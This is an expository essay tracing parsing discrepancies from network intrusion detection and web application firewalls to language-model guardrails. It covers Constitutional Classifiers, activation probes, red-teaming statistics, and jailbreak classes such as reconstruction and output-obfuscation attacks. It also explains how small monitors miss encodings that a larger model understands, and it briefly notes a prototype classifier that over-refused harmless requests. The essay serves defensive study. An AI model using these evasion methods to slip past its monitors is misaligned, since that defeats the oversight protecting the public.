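Ptacek and Newsham's second argument was that a passive IDS fails open. It inspects copies of packets, so the originals still reach their destination when it stops working. An attacker who can crash it can then attack the network as if it weren't there. A firewall that carries all the traffic can fail closed, since nothing gets through if it crashes. Better programming can make crashes rarer, but a passive IDS will always fail open, which is why Ptacek and Newsham call the weakness inherent.

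Many intrusion detection systems tried to make up for being passive by instructing a router to block an attacker's address. But senders can forge addresses, so someone could send fake attacks that seemed to come from an essential service, such as the servers that look up website names, and the system would cut the network off from that service. Ptacek and Newsham thought these features might do more harm than good.

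### Rewriting the traffic

An IDS could treat ambiguous traffic as an attack. Ptacek and Newsham thought this better than nothing, but an alarm that can't identify the attack is much less useful to the person who receives it. Handley, Paxson and Kreibich (2001), in *Network Intrusion Detection*, added that real networks carry a surprising amount of strange but harmless traffic, including overlapping fragments that contradict each other. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which publishes security advice, says instead that overlapping fragments should not occur in normal traffic and that an IDS could raise an alarm or drop them. Neither source gives counts, so an operator would have to measure how often overlapping fragments occur before relying on this rule.

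Handley and colleagues instead proposed normalization, which rewrites input into one unambiguous form so that the filter and the protected system interpret it the same way. All incoming traffic passes through their normalizer, a device placed in front of the intrusion detection system.

In their example, the sender sends two versions of each letter in a four-letter word: *n* or *r*, then *i* or *o*, then *c* or *o*, then *e* or *t*. This gives 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 possible words, including "nice" and "root". The word the target receives depends on its software and on which packets reach it.

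An IDS could analyse all 16 readings, a method called bifurcating analysis. This works when there are few readings, but *n* letters with two versions each produce 2<sup>n</sup> readings, and an attacker can keep adding letters until the IDS runs out of memory.

The normalizer keeps the first version of each letter to arrive and replaces any later version that contradicts it. In the example, the IDS and the target both receive the meaningless word "noct". The IDS no longer has to predict how the target would read the original packets, because the target never receives them.

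Handley and colleagues went through the packet headers field by field to find as many exploitable ambiguities as possible. They identified 73 normalizations and implemented 54. Other researchers had arrived at the same idea independently, including Smart and colleagues with their fingerprint scrubber.

Rewriting traffic can disrupt useful network functions. A normalizer can raise a low time-to-live counter so that every packet reaches its target, but this breaks *traceroute*, a common diagnostic tool that relies on packets expiring along the way. The normalizer can also remove the flag that prevents routers from fragmenting a packet, which interferes with the method computers use to find the largest packet a route can carry. Handley and colleagues left these choices to each site and warned that people tend to undervalue the functions they would lose.

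A normalizer that restarts during a connection also loses the settings the two computers agreed on when they opened it, because they don't send those settings again. Fast long-distance connections need one of these settings to perform well, and the researchers knew of no fully reliable way to recover its value. To remove the ambiguity, a site would have to forbid the setting or store its value somewhere that survives a restart.

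Because the normalizer carries the traffic, it can fail closed, meaning that traffic stops if it fails. But attackers could overload it to force it to drop legitimate connections. On a PC costing less than $1,000, the researchers' program processed a realistic sample of traffic at 101,000 packets per second. They concluded that a version built into the operating system could keep up with a connection carrying 100 megabits per second in each direction. However, the test moved packets within memory, not across a network.

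Normalization also left one kind of ambiguity unresolved. The rules for internet connections let a sender mark a point in the data as urgent. If the sender marks the *b* in "robot", the receiving program may get either "robot" or "root", depending on how one of its options is set. The normalizer has no access to that setting, and both readings are valid. Handley and colleagues thought this did little harm in practice, because the programs they knew of kept the option fixed for a whole connection, so an IDS could follow both readings. But normalizing packets does not help when the meaning of the data depends on the application.

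### Copying the target's behaviour

The other way to make the two readings agree is to leave the traffic unchanged and give the IDS information about the computers it protects. Handley and colleagues had considered this but doubted that a large site could compile the information. The IDS would also need a model of every version of every operating system and application in use, which they called potentially an immense task.

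Active Mapping, a method from 2003, made the task manageable by covering only the network's layout and how each computer handles TCP/IP. It builds a profile of each computer, much as an outsider would fingerprint it, and the IDS uses the profile to interpret ambiguous packets. This adds little runtime work and avoids the side effects of normalization. However, the profiles must be kept up to date, and they can't show that a computer has just run out of memory. The IDS also remains passive, so it still fails open.

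Snort adopted the same principle for fragments. In October 2004 its creator announced an experimental component called Frag3 in *Frag3 in CVS HEAD* (Roesch, 2004), listing "target-based fragment reassembly" as the first improvement. *Re: Verified evasion in Snort* (mwatchinski, 2006), a mailing-list post from Sourcefire, the company behind Snort, gives fragment-based evasions as the reason for the rewrite. An operator could now assign a policy to each address, and Snort would reassemble fragments the way the computer at that address did.

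A Sourcefire patent, *Device, system and method for analysis of fragments in a fragment train*, describes another benefit of an IDS knowing which system it is protecting. The IDS can ignore attacks that couldn't work there, such as a Windows exploit sent to a Unix computer, so it raises fewer irrelevant alarms. Cisco's current product documentation still covers the method in *Target-Based Defragmentation Policies*, which explains that two computers with different operating systems may reassemble the same overlapping fragments differently.

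Matching addresses to operating systems required ongoing work. In Hin (2005), *frag3 configuration*, a Snort user responsible for a network with room for about 65,000 addresses called the task "almost impossible" and asked for advice. This is only one user's complaint, but Handley and colleagues had predicted the difficulty.

Copying other systems' behaviour also made the IDS more complicated, and the new code had flaws. Juniper Networks' *UDP: Snort frag3 Preprocessor Fragmented IP Packet Detection Evasion* describes one in Snort 2.4.3, which reassembled certain fragments incorrectly and could miss attacks it would normally recognise. The flaw could also stop Snort, leaving detection off until someone restarted Snort by hand.

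Even when an IDS correctly detects an attack, an analyst may dismiss the alarm as a mistake. The SANS Internet Storm Center points out that the analyst may investigate with software that reassembles the fragments differently from Snort, and so see nothing wrong. The Center prefers to scrub the traffic, which removes the fragments before the IDS or the analyst has to interpret them, though it acknowledges that scrubbing also has drawbacks.

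### The same flaw in web requests

An inline WAF avoids much of the passive sensor's uncertainty because it can hold a complete request and decide whether to forward it. But it still has to parse the request, and the application behind it parses it again with different software.

*WAFFLED* (Akhavani, Jabiyev et al., 2025) tested whether the two agree. Many earlier ways of getting past WAFs disguised the attack itself, for instance by encoding it. *WAFFLED* left the attack unchanged and altered only the structure of the request around it. Each of the WAFs would have blocked the attack in an ordinary request, so if it got through, the WAF had probably misread the request.

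They studied three formats that browsers and programs use to send data to websites: JSON, XML and multipart forms, which can carry several fields and files in one request. Each format has its own way of marking where one piece of data ends and the next begins. If the WAF and the application place those boundaries differently, the WAF may check harmless text and never examine the part that contains the attack.

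The researchers used a fuzzer, a program that generates many varied inputs to find errors. It sent 373,670 requests through five web application firewalls (WAFs), ModSecurity and those from AWS, Cloudflare, Google and Microsoft, all with default settings. The WAFs sat in front of small test applications built with seven popular web frameworks.

A request counted as a bypass only if the WAF let it through and the framework then extracted the attack intact. The second condition is needed because most WAFs forward malformed requests they can't interpret. Without it, more than half of the altered requests would have counted as bypasses, including many that would have been useless to an attacker because no framework could read them.

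The researchers then removed alterations that contributed nothing, to avoid counting the same trick twice when an irrelevant change was added. This left 1,207 bypasses: 557 using JSON, 351 using multipart forms and 299 using XML. The total counts combinations of a WAF and a framework, so it is much larger than the number of separate flaws. Akhavani and colleagues sorted the alterations into 24 classes.

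The paper's abstract reports bypasses of all five WAFs, but its results show none against AWS and at least one against each of the other four. Every framework also had at least one. The paper takes the AWS result as evidence that strict parsing prevents these attacks. That is plausible, but the researchers tested AWS only from outside and did not establish why the attacks failed.

A WAF that misreads multipart forms can expose even sites that don't use them, because an attacker can often choose the format. In a survey of real websites, Akhavani and colleagues found only two that used multipart forms, while more than two-thirds used the simpler standard encoding for web forms. When the researchers resubmitted the latter group's forms as multipart, more than 90% of those sites gave the same response.

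The survey was small. It began with the password-reset pages of 100 popular sites, and the researchers excluded about half for reasons such as language or a CAPTCHA. They sent no attacks to these sites, so the 90% figure measures the share that accept a second format, not the share that are vulnerable. The finding is still useful because a site's owner could close this route by rejecting formats that the application doesn't need.

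### A proxy that rebuilds the request

To prevent the bypasses, Akhavani and colleagues built HTTP-Normalizer, a proxy that receives requests before the WAF does. It parses each multipart form strictly according to the published standards and rejects any that violates them or uses an outdated feature. If the form passes, the proxy extracts the necessary parts and forwards a new request built from them instead of the original text. The new request can't contain the malformed structures behind the bypasses.

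The researchers tested the proxy on 63 of the multipart bypasses, covering all 12 classes they had found for that format. The proxy rejected 55 and rewrote the other 8, which Cloudflare's WAF then blocked. The proxy also accepted a set of valid forms from the test suites of three software projects.

This shows that strict parsing can stop the multipart attacks, but the paper's broader claims go further than its evidence. The proxy doesn't yet handle JSON or XML, which account for most of the bypasses. The researchers reported no speed measurements and did not test the proxy on live traffic, where older or badly written programs might send requests that break the standards without harmful intent. They acknowledge that vendors may tolerate such requests to keep customers' applications working. Handley and colleagues faced a similar choice in 2001 between removing ambiguity and preserving functions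 that people use.

All four affected vendors or projects acknowledged the reports. Google classified the problem as a vulnerability in its "Insecure by Default" category and paid a reward. Cloudflare said it was working on a fix, and ModSecurity's maintainers confirmed the bypasses in a version of the Core Rule Set. Microsoft confirmed them in its former default rule set, which it was already replacing with a newer one that addressed them.

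Microsoft's answer complicates the paper's argument that the choice of rules made little difference. A rule set can reject malformed requests as well as recognise attacks, so better rules may partly compensate for a lenient parser.

### One strict reading

Between 1998 and 2025, the best-documented discrepancies moved from packets to web formats. Packet discrepancies remained, and Akhavani and colleagues cite SymTCP, a 2020 project that automatically searched for them in systems that inspect packets. But vendors had workable remedies by then, and web applications gave attackers a larger and less uniform set of parsers to exploit.

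The remedies worked where the filter and the target interpreted traffic the same way. Normalizers gave both the same rewritten traffic, while Snort copied the target's rules for interpreting traffic. Normalization was more dependable because it didn't require an accurate record of every computer, but it worked only where a standard defined a correct form and the operator was willing to reject or alter traffic that didn't conform.

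Parsing discrepancies should recur in altered form in language model guardrails wherever a separate classifier, such as Llama Guard, interprets a prompt independently of the model it protects. An exchange classifier, which judges a model's input and output together, has some of the information that a passive IDS lacked, because the output shows how the model read the prompt. Strict parsing can still protect the web request that carries a prompt and the structured calls a model makes to software tools. It can't prevent different readings of the prompt itself, because no standard gives an English sentence a single correct reading.

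## Why guardrails misread what the model understands

Network filters misread traffic mostly because they followed different rules from the computers behind them. A guardrail can misread a prompt because it is less capable than the model it protects. Checking every message with a second large model is expensive, so operators often use a small one, which may fail to interpret text that the protected model understands easily. A guardrail that receives only the prompt or only the answer may also miss a harmful meaning that depends on both.

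### A small monitor and a large model

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on two years of government testing, warns that a more capable model may even be easier to attack if its defences don't improve with it. For example, an attacker could converse with the model in a language or encoding that a weaker monitoring model doesn't understand. The institute also found that models' scores on a science benchmark accounted for only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to attacks from a public competition. More capable models therefore don't seem to be safer by default, although this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a weak monitor.

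*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) came closer to isolating it. Researchers from Anthropic trained separate classifiers of four sizes to recognise prompts seeking help with biological weapons. The smallest needed about 0.6% as much computation as the guarded model, and the largest about 25%. The researchers also made a classifier by retraining only the last layer of the guarded model, so it reused nearly everything the model had already computed about the prompt. This version slightly outperformed the largest separate classifier.

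The classifier built on the larger model had an advantage on unfamiliar prompts. It did worse than separate classifiers on prompts like those in the training data, but matched them on the final test, which included disguises absent from that data. The researchers think that building on the larger model helped the classifier generalise to these disguises. But none of the attackers whose prompts appeared in the test was targeting these classifiers, so the results may not hold against someone who is.

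*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested three of Google's Gemini models with the same instructions for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. On short requests, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite missed 11% and the more capable Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 9%. When the researchers placed harmful requests in very long prompts full of code, Flash Lite missed 55% and Flash only 6%. A small monitor can therefore look adequate on plain requests and fail on harder ones. A larger model doesn't always do better, though, since the still larger Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 13% of the requests in long prompts.

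### Judging the prompt and the answer apart

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a design with one classifier for prompts and another for answers. Training began with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Anthropic used its model Claude to generate prompts and answers in every category, then translated them into other languages and rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks.

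This is close to the opposite of normalization, since Anthropic left the input alone and trained the classifiers on many different forms of it.

The company tested a prototype by red teaming, in which people are authorised to try to defeat a system's safeguards. Over two months, 183 participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a universal jailbreak, one that works across most requests in a domain. To qualify, a jailbreak had to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Nobody found one, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

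In February 2025 Anthropic put a model guarded by Constitutional Classifiers online for a week and invited the public to attack it. Over about 3,700 hours, 339 people found one universal jailbreak and another that Anthropic considered borderline. The conditions favoured the attackers, because an automatic grader showed them whether an answer was detailed enough to count and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. The UK AI Security Institute has since reported an automated attack that also succeeded against Constitutional Classifiers.

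Anthropic published a successor in January 2026. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report that further testing of the old design had found two classes of weakness:

- In a reconstruction attack, the sender spreads a harmful request across pieces that look harmless separately, and the model puts them back together.
- In an output obfuscation attack, the model disguises its answer, sometimes so that nobody could interpret the answer without the prompt.

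Both tend to make the model's answers worse, but by very different amounts.

A reconstruction attack resembles the fragmented attacks that intrusion detection systems (IDSs) missed in 1998, but the guardrail's task is harder. Each fragment of a packet carries a number that gives its position, so an IDS can reassemble the packet by following a fixed rule. In a prompt, the assembly instructions are written in ordinary language or code, and the guardrail has to interpret them as accurately as the model does.

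### Checking the answer against the prompt

The successor replaced both classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It first checks the prompt alone. As the model writes its answer, the classifier checks each new batch of text along with the preceding conversation and can stop the answer partway through.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues expected that classifying the whole exchange would help against both weaknesses. Pieces of a request that look harmless in the prompt often become recognisable once the model starts to assemble them, and a disguised answer is easier to recognise beside the instructions for disguising it. The existing prompt classifier also worked well on whole exchanges, so the change needed no new training method.

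An intrusion detection system that tracks connections also uses earlier packets to interpret later ones, but an exchange classifier can check its interpretation of the prompt against what the model has begun to write. This evidence arrives only after the model starts answering, which would be a serious problem for a passive sensor but matters less for a guardrail that can withhold the rest of the answer.

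Judging the whole exchange gives the classifier the missing context but doesn't make it more capable. Anthropic built its first exchange classifier from Claude Haiku 3.5, a small model, and used it to guard the much larger Claude Opus 4.

### What the red teaming found

Anthropic paid outside red-teamers to attack the old design and three versions of the new one. They had to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A language model graded the answers against criteria drawn from an unguarded model's answers, and an answer counted if it scored at least half as well as the unguarded model's. An attack that succeeded on more than five questions was a high-risk vulnerability. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report these totals:

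| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per million queries | Attacks that answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1 |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0 |
| Final system, with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0 |

Anthropic said in its announcement that the exchange classifier "cut successful jailbreaking attempts by more than half". The rate did fall by that much, but the numbers behind it are small. The old design and the exchange classifier had 15 high-risk vulnerabilities between them, and the exchange classifier received 24.5% of the queries. If the two were equally robust, it would have had about 3.7 of the 15 on average. The probability of two or fewer would be

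P(X ≤ 2) ≈ 0.25, where X ~ Binomial(15, 0.245).

A result this favourable would happen by chance about one time in four, even if every query were an independent attempt. But one skilled person may have made several of the discoveries, which would make the counts even weaker evidence.

The time needed to find a universal jailbreak supports the same conclusion, but only weakly. The four found against the old design took an average of 27 hours, and the only one found against the exchange classifier took 100. The red-teamers reported these hours themselves, and one discovery is not enough to estimate an average. The two designs also guarded different models, though Cunningham, Wei and colleagues doubt that this affected the comparison much, because earlier work had found that robustness depended mainly on the classifier.

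Pooling the three newer designs gives somewhat better evidence. Together they had 8 high-risk vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If they were no more robust than the old design, a split at least this favourable would occur about 4% of the time. But Anthropic changed the programme before testing the last two. It replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with grading criteria, raised the top reward from $25,000 or more to $35,000, and paid less for attacks that answered fewer questions. The samples and the larger prize should have helped the attackers, but the lower payments may have discouraged them from submitting partial successes, so the net effect is unclear.

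No participant in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage version, but a footnote in the paper reports that expert red-teamers working outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort. The bounty programme's result therefore doesn't mean that experts would fail to find one.

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak. At the old design's rate, they would have found about one universal jailbreak on average in the same number of queries, with roughly a one-in-three chance of finding none. The result is encouraging, and the final system had the lowest vulnerability rate of the four, but the test was too small to establish how much more robust it is.

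In its trends report, which covers models released up to October 2025, the UK AI Security Institute said it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. Willison (2026) noted in June that Anthropic still reported no universal jailbreak of a later model, Claude Mythos. Anthropic said that one jailbreak, which had prompted a response from the US government, was potentially narrow.

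### Using the model's own reading

The final system also includes a linear probe, a small classifier that reads the guarded model's activations. These are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes each token, a word or part of a word. A probe doesn't have to interpret the text from scratch, because the model has already done so. At each token, the basic version calculates

*p*<sub>t</sub> = σ(*W*<sup>T</sup>ψ<sub>t</sub> + *b*).

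- *p*<sub>t</sub> is the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful, based on the text up to token *t*.
- ψ<sub>t</sub> (psi) is the list of activations at that token, from one layer of the model or several.
- *W* is a list of weights, one for each activation, which the probe learns in training. *W*<sup>T</sup>ψ<sub>t</sub> multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results.
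- *b* is a constant, also learned, that raises or lowers every score.
- σ (sigma) is the function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−z</sup>), which converts any number into a probability. A total of 0 becomes 50%, and a total of 3 becomes about 95%.

The probe had to score every token, but each training example had only one label for the whole exchange. If two exchanges began with the same harmless paragraph and only one turned harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards 50% for that paragraph. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues instead gave most weight to the tokens where the probe's own score was highest, so the probe was barely penalised for low scores on a harmless opening. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd token wouldn't trigger an alarm.

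They tested the probe on about 7,000 earlier red-teaming exchanges, all by people whose work they had excluded from the training data. It performed almost as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. It worked best when it used activations from every layer of the model, letting through about 1.4% of the attacks.

Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked better than using either alone. Their scores matched less closely than those of two text classifiers, so each could often catch what the other missed. The researchers chose the best weights for the combination using the test data, which inflates the result, but equal weights did nearly as well. In the final system, the probe screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to the text classifier, and the two scores then count about equally.

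Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool because an attacker can manipulate a model's output more easily than its internal representations. This is plausible, but Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had warned that probes might do worse under direct attack, partly because they are built into the model the attacker is trying to manipulate. Kramár and colleagues also report that their techniques did not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence. Anthropic's red teaming tested the probe and the text classifier together, so it doesn't show how robust the probe is on its own.

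### What probes still miss

A probe can have access to the model's interpretation and still miss the harmful part. The simplest probe that Kramár and colleagues tested averaged its score over the whole prompt. They trained it on short prompts, and it missed 99% of attacks in very long ones because thousands of harmless tokens diluted the few harmful ones. The design they selected calculates a weighted average for each run of ten tokens and uses the highest. It missed 3% of these attacks, although they also trained it only on short prompts.

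No design did best on every test. The selected probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text, missed 14%. For attacks rewritten as stories, the probe missed 42% and Flash missed 21%. The study covered only inputs, so the probes could not check the model's answer against the prompt. Google has nevertheless used the findings to deploy probes in Gemini.

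Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built a probe for Reflection AI's model Beam. The probe updates a running summary at each token, so its score can depend on much earlier parts of a session. They compared it with Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model that read the text, and set both to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a calibration set. The probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages and Kimi K3 detected 72.7%. A probe without the running summary detected 83.3%, though it also flagged slightly fewer harmless passages.

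The comparison with Kimi K3 doesn't show how much of the probe's advantage came from reading activations. The probe was trained on more than a million labelled passages, while Kimi K3 was given only written instructions and one attempt at each passage. The two also detected similar shares of harmful sessions, 94.1% and 92.6%, so the probe's main strength was locating the harm within a session. On isolated requests, Kimi K3 and two other text-reading models did better than the probe when false alarms had to be rare.

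Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that had already succeeded against Beam. The share of all attempts that succeeded undetected fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. But the attacking program had developed those attacks without feedback from the probe, and 16 of the 88 harmful tasks still had at least one undetected success.

OpenAI has adopted the method too. It says two of its GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, run with classifiers that read activations and can stop an unsafe answer while the model is writing it. It credits them with helping make its safeguards significantly more robust against cyber abuse.

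### Language has no standard form

Handley and colleagues' normalizer could discard conflicting copies of the same data because the copies were supposed to be identical. Prompts have no equivalent rule, since people can phrase the same request in many ways, and the same sentence can be harmless in one conversation and harmful in another. Sometimes the user wants the ambiguity, as in a poem or a riddle.

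An operator could have a program restate every prompt in plain language before the guardrail and the model receive it. To do this reliably, the program would have to understand the prompt about as well as the model does, so the original problem would return. Any mistake would also change what the user asked. Normalization can still help at the level of characters, where published standards exist. For example, removing invisible characters ensures that the guardrail and the model receive the same letters, but they can still interpret the words differently.

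Operators can also reject what a filter is likely to misread, as strict parsers reject malformed web requests. The constitution that Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used for their training data forbids teaching the model a new cipher. A classifier can then block the attempt without decoding the message, but it also refuses some people who just enjoy ciphers.

Probes are closer to the other remedy for network filters, which is to copy the target's behaviour, but they need no profile of the target because they use the model's activations, the results of its own processing. But the developer must train a probe for each model, and the probe needs access to that model's activations. A bank that rents a model over the internet usually lacks that access, so it must rely on the provider's probe or a separate text classifier.

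Many guardrails interpret input separately from the model they protect. The same separation caused the old parsing failures in firewalls, and Anthropic's red-teamers exploited it in guardrails. Here it creates a gap in ability and context between the guardrail and the model, which no rewriting rule can close. This gap should last longest where a small text classifier guards a much larger model, particularly if the classifier sees only one side of the exchange. Where providers combine probes with classifiers that see both sides, more of the remaining failures should come from requests that the model interprets correctly but the probe has not learned to recognise as harmful.

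## How attackers vary known attacks and defenders update filters

A filter can interpret a request exactly as the system it protects does and still miss an attack that differs from those its makers anticipated. Attackers have produced such variants for as long as filters have existed. Defenders add rules after each one, and have also looked for types of rule that cover many variants.

### Why one pattern catches one form

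Signature writers often start from a published exploit and pick a string that identifies it. But many different inputs can trigger the same flaw, and the chosen string may appear in only a few of them. Mutz and colleagues call the set of inputs that the signature matches *S* and the set of inputs that work as attacks *A*. An attacker who changes the string moves the attack outside *S* while keeping it inside *A*.

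SQL injection shows how large *A* can be. Many web applications query their databases in a language called SQL. If an application pastes a visitor's text straight into a query, the visitor can add instructions to the query. SQL allows many ways of writing the same instruction, and a signature for one misses the rest.

Rule writers mostly used regular expressions, patterns that can each match many different strings. They could widen a pattern whenever a variant got through, but a wider pattern also matched more harmless text. According to *Simplifying SQL Injection Detection* (Bailey, 2012), Nick Galbreath, then director of engineering at Etsy, called the result "regular expression soup" and said nobody could debug or test it.

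Hansen and Patterson had given a theoretical reason for the difficulty at the 2005 Black Hat security conference. A legitimate input changes a query's meaning but not its structure. Any password, for example, fills one slot in the query, while an injection adds new parts. Matching a pattern against the input alone can't reliably show whether the input will change the structure, because that also depends on the rest of the query.

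### Old disguises in new combinations

The number of variants grows quickly when attackers combine disguises. In late 2010 Stonesoft, a Finnish company that sold intrusion prevention systems (IPSs), announced that it had discovered "advanced evasion techniques", which apply several disguises at once, possibly at different network protocol layers. iTnews' *A history of advanced evasion techniques* repeated the claim with little skepticism, reporting that most products coped with the older techniques but that the combinations could get past virtually any of them.

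The article's figure of "2180 possible combinations" is probably a misprint for 2<sup>180</sup>, the number that 180 independent on-or-off choices would produce. That number, about 1.5 × 10<sup>54</sup>, doesn't measure how many weaknesses a product has, because a product that correctly undoes one disguise undoes it in every combination that includes it.

The idea of combining disguises also predated Stonesoft's work. Kyöstilä's 2014 master's thesis at Aalto University, *The effectiveness of evasion techniques against intrusion prevention systems*, lists an automated tool from 2002 and several more from 2004. In one of the 2004 projects, Gorton and Champion concluded that a product could miss a combination of disguises even if it caught each one separately. Stonesoft added scale and publicity, and in 2012 it released a free tool that let anyone test their own equipment.

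The vendors' products are better evidence of their response than their press statements. Kyöstilä used Stonesoft's tool to test 11 IPSs (ten commercial products and Snort). He made each as strict as he could without stopping normal traffic and confirmed that it blocked the plain attack. He then ran four experiments on each product, each with a million disguised attacks. Only one product blocked all the attacks that used a single, carefully tuned disguise. Attacks that combined disguises got past almost all the products.

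These results weaken both sides of the 2010 argument. Most vendors' products still missed the techniques, even though the vendors could fairly have called them old. Stonesoft was right that products were vulnerable, but combining disguises was not the main reason, since single disguises from the 1990s could still work after some tuning. Kyöstilä suspected that some vendors had never implemented normalization and reassembly properly. His test covered only two old exploits, and one of the 11 products came from Stonesoft, which had written the test tool. McAfee, another of the vendors he tested, had bought Stonesoft in 2013.

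### Adding up weak signals

The OWASP Core Rule Set (CRS), the rule collection that many web application firewalls use, originally let each rule decide alone, so the first match blocked the request. Version 2.0 introduced scoring. Each matching rule adds points to a running total, and the firewall blocks the request if

*s*<sub>1</sub> + *s*<sub>2</sub> + … + *s*<sub>n</sub> ≥ *T*,

where *s*<sub>1</sub> to *s*<sub>n</sub> are the scores of the rules that matched and *T* is a threshold the operator sets. According to OWASP CRS's *Anomaly Scoring*, a critical match adds 5 points by default, an error 4, a warning 3 and a notice 2. The recommended threshold for requests is 5. A missing header that earns 2 points is therefore harmless by itself, but together with a warning it gets the request blocked.

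At that threshold, one critical match is still enough to block a request, so most attacks face much the same test as before. Overlap between rules protects against variants. More than 50 rules cover SQL injection, and a real attack can easily score 15 or 20, so an attack disguised to evade one rule is often still blocked. A rare attack that only one rule covers scores 5, so it gets through if an operator raises the threshold to reduce false alarms.

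Version 2.0 effectively forced users to adopt scoring. LevelBlue's *Traditional vs. Anomaly Scoring Detection Modes* explains that in November 2010 the maintainers decided they had "jumped the gun" and should let users choose. They made it easier to switch between the two modes and restored single-rule blocking as the default, which was easier for newcomers to understand and ran faster because it stopped at the first match. But operators who wanted to change a rule in this mode usually copied it, edited the copy and disabled the original, so heavily customised installations did not receive later improvements. Scoring eventually prevailed, and is used in both version 3 of the rule set and Cloudflare's *OWASP evaluation example*, a documentation page from April 2026.

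Overlap between rules helps less when one disguise defeats many of them for the same reason. When OWASP CRS postponed the release of version 4.0, it announced that participants in a bug bounty had produced more than 100 attacks that the whole rule set missed.

### Reading input as SQL

Galbreath tried to get rid of the patterns. In July 2012 he released libinjection, a free software library that reads a visitor's text as if it were SQL and breaks it into tokens, such as numbers, keywords and operators. He found existing SQL parsers unsuitable because each handled only its own dialect and expected complete, correct code.

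The library then simplifies the tokens. A phone number with hyphens can pass for a subtraction, so libinjection merges a run of arithmetic into one number. Bailey reports that only the number's presence matters to the detector, not its value. After testing millions of inputs, Galbreath found that the first five tokens were enough to separate attacks from ordinary text, so the library could stop early even on a very long input.

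Black Hat's *libinjection* (2012) describes a library trained on tens of thousands of real attacks and hundreds of millions of inputs from a large website. Galbreath explains in his slides that the library's last step is still a comparison with known attacks. Libinjection is therefore a signature system that matches structure instead of spelling. One stored sequence of tokens covers every way of spelling it, but an attack with an unfamiliar structure can still get through. The method also requires an attack language with a grammar. ModSecurity adopted the library alongside its other rules.

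### Why learned detectors struggled

All these methods start from known attacks. Researchers had long hoped that a system could instead learn what normal traffic looks like and flag whatever departed from it. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why so much research had led to so few working installations, and attributed this more to the task than to the algorithms.

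Machine learning is best at recognising examples like those in its training data. A spam filter, for example, learns from many examples of both spam and ordinary mail. An anomaly detector usually learns from normal traffic alone and treats everything else as suspect. This assumes that the training data contain every form of normal behaviour, the "closed world" of the paper's title. The assumption fails on real networks because even healthy traffic can vary enormously over short periods.

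Mistakes in intrusion detection also do more harm than a wrong book recommendation from an online shop, because every false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed intrusion can do great damage. Even a correct alarm may not help much, since unusual traffic is not necessarily hostile and the alarm comes with no explanation of what was found. Sommer and Paxson called this the semantic gap. Progress was also hard to measure because organisations rarely share their traffic. The best-known public data came from evaluations in 1998 and 1999, and Kyöstilä notes that critics had questioned how the organisers ran them.

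Sommer and Paxson advised researchers to choose a narrow threat and to find out why a detector succeeds before trusting its results, but they did not dismiss machine learning.

Attackers could adapt to learned detectors too. Some attack code rewrites itself for every use, which defeats signatures but makes the traffic statistically unusual. Kyöstilä reports that Fogla and colleagues then showed that such code could imitate normal traffic. In *WAF-A-MoLE* (2020), Demetrio, Valenza and colleagues reported that automatic rewriting also got SQL injections past web application firewalls that used machine learning.

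### Log4j in December 2021

Log4j is a free component that records what a program is doing, and developers have built it into thousands of products. In 2013, its volunteers accepted a feature that made it act on certain instructions inside the text it recorded. Those instructions could make it fetch code from another computer and run it. Programs often record parts of what visitors send, so an attacker only had to put such an instruction into a request.

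An Alibaba engineer reported the Log4j flaw privately on 24 November 2021. It became public on 9 December, a day before the corrected version came out. Graham-Cumming and Martinho, in *Exploitation of Log4j CVE-2021-44228 before public disclosure and evolution of evasion*, report that Cloudflare recorded the first attempt to exploit it nine minutes after disclosure. Cloudflare published its first notice about the flaw on 10 December and eventually set all three of its new rules to block, according to its *CVE-2021-44228* (2021). The rules stopped an average of 5,483 requests a minute on 10 December and 27,439 a minute on 12 December.

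Simple rules worked at first because attackers used the instruction in its plain form. Disguises were fairly rare for a couple of days, and then they became common. Some were ordinary character encodings, which a competent WAF can reverse before it applies its rules. Others exploited Log4j's instruction language, which can build a word out of pieces, so the word the rules looked for no longer had to appear in the request. Graham-Cumming and Martinho concluded that WAF vendors should treat any such instruction as suspicious, whatever it contained.

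OWASP CRS's *CRS and Log4j / Log4Shell / CVE-2021-44228* (2021) kept a dated log of how volunteers arrived at a similar answer:

| Date | Change or advice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 13 December | Extend an existing rule to two request headers, and optionally to all of them | Attackers were using headers that the rule did not inspect |
| 14 December | Stop the new draft rules from searching the request body | Users reported false alarms |
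| 15 December | Add a short, broad rule | Published disguises were making the drafts ever more complicated |
| 15 December, evening | Cover a second type of instruction and limit how far the pattern searches | The second type was open to similar abuse, and some inputs could make the pattern very slow |
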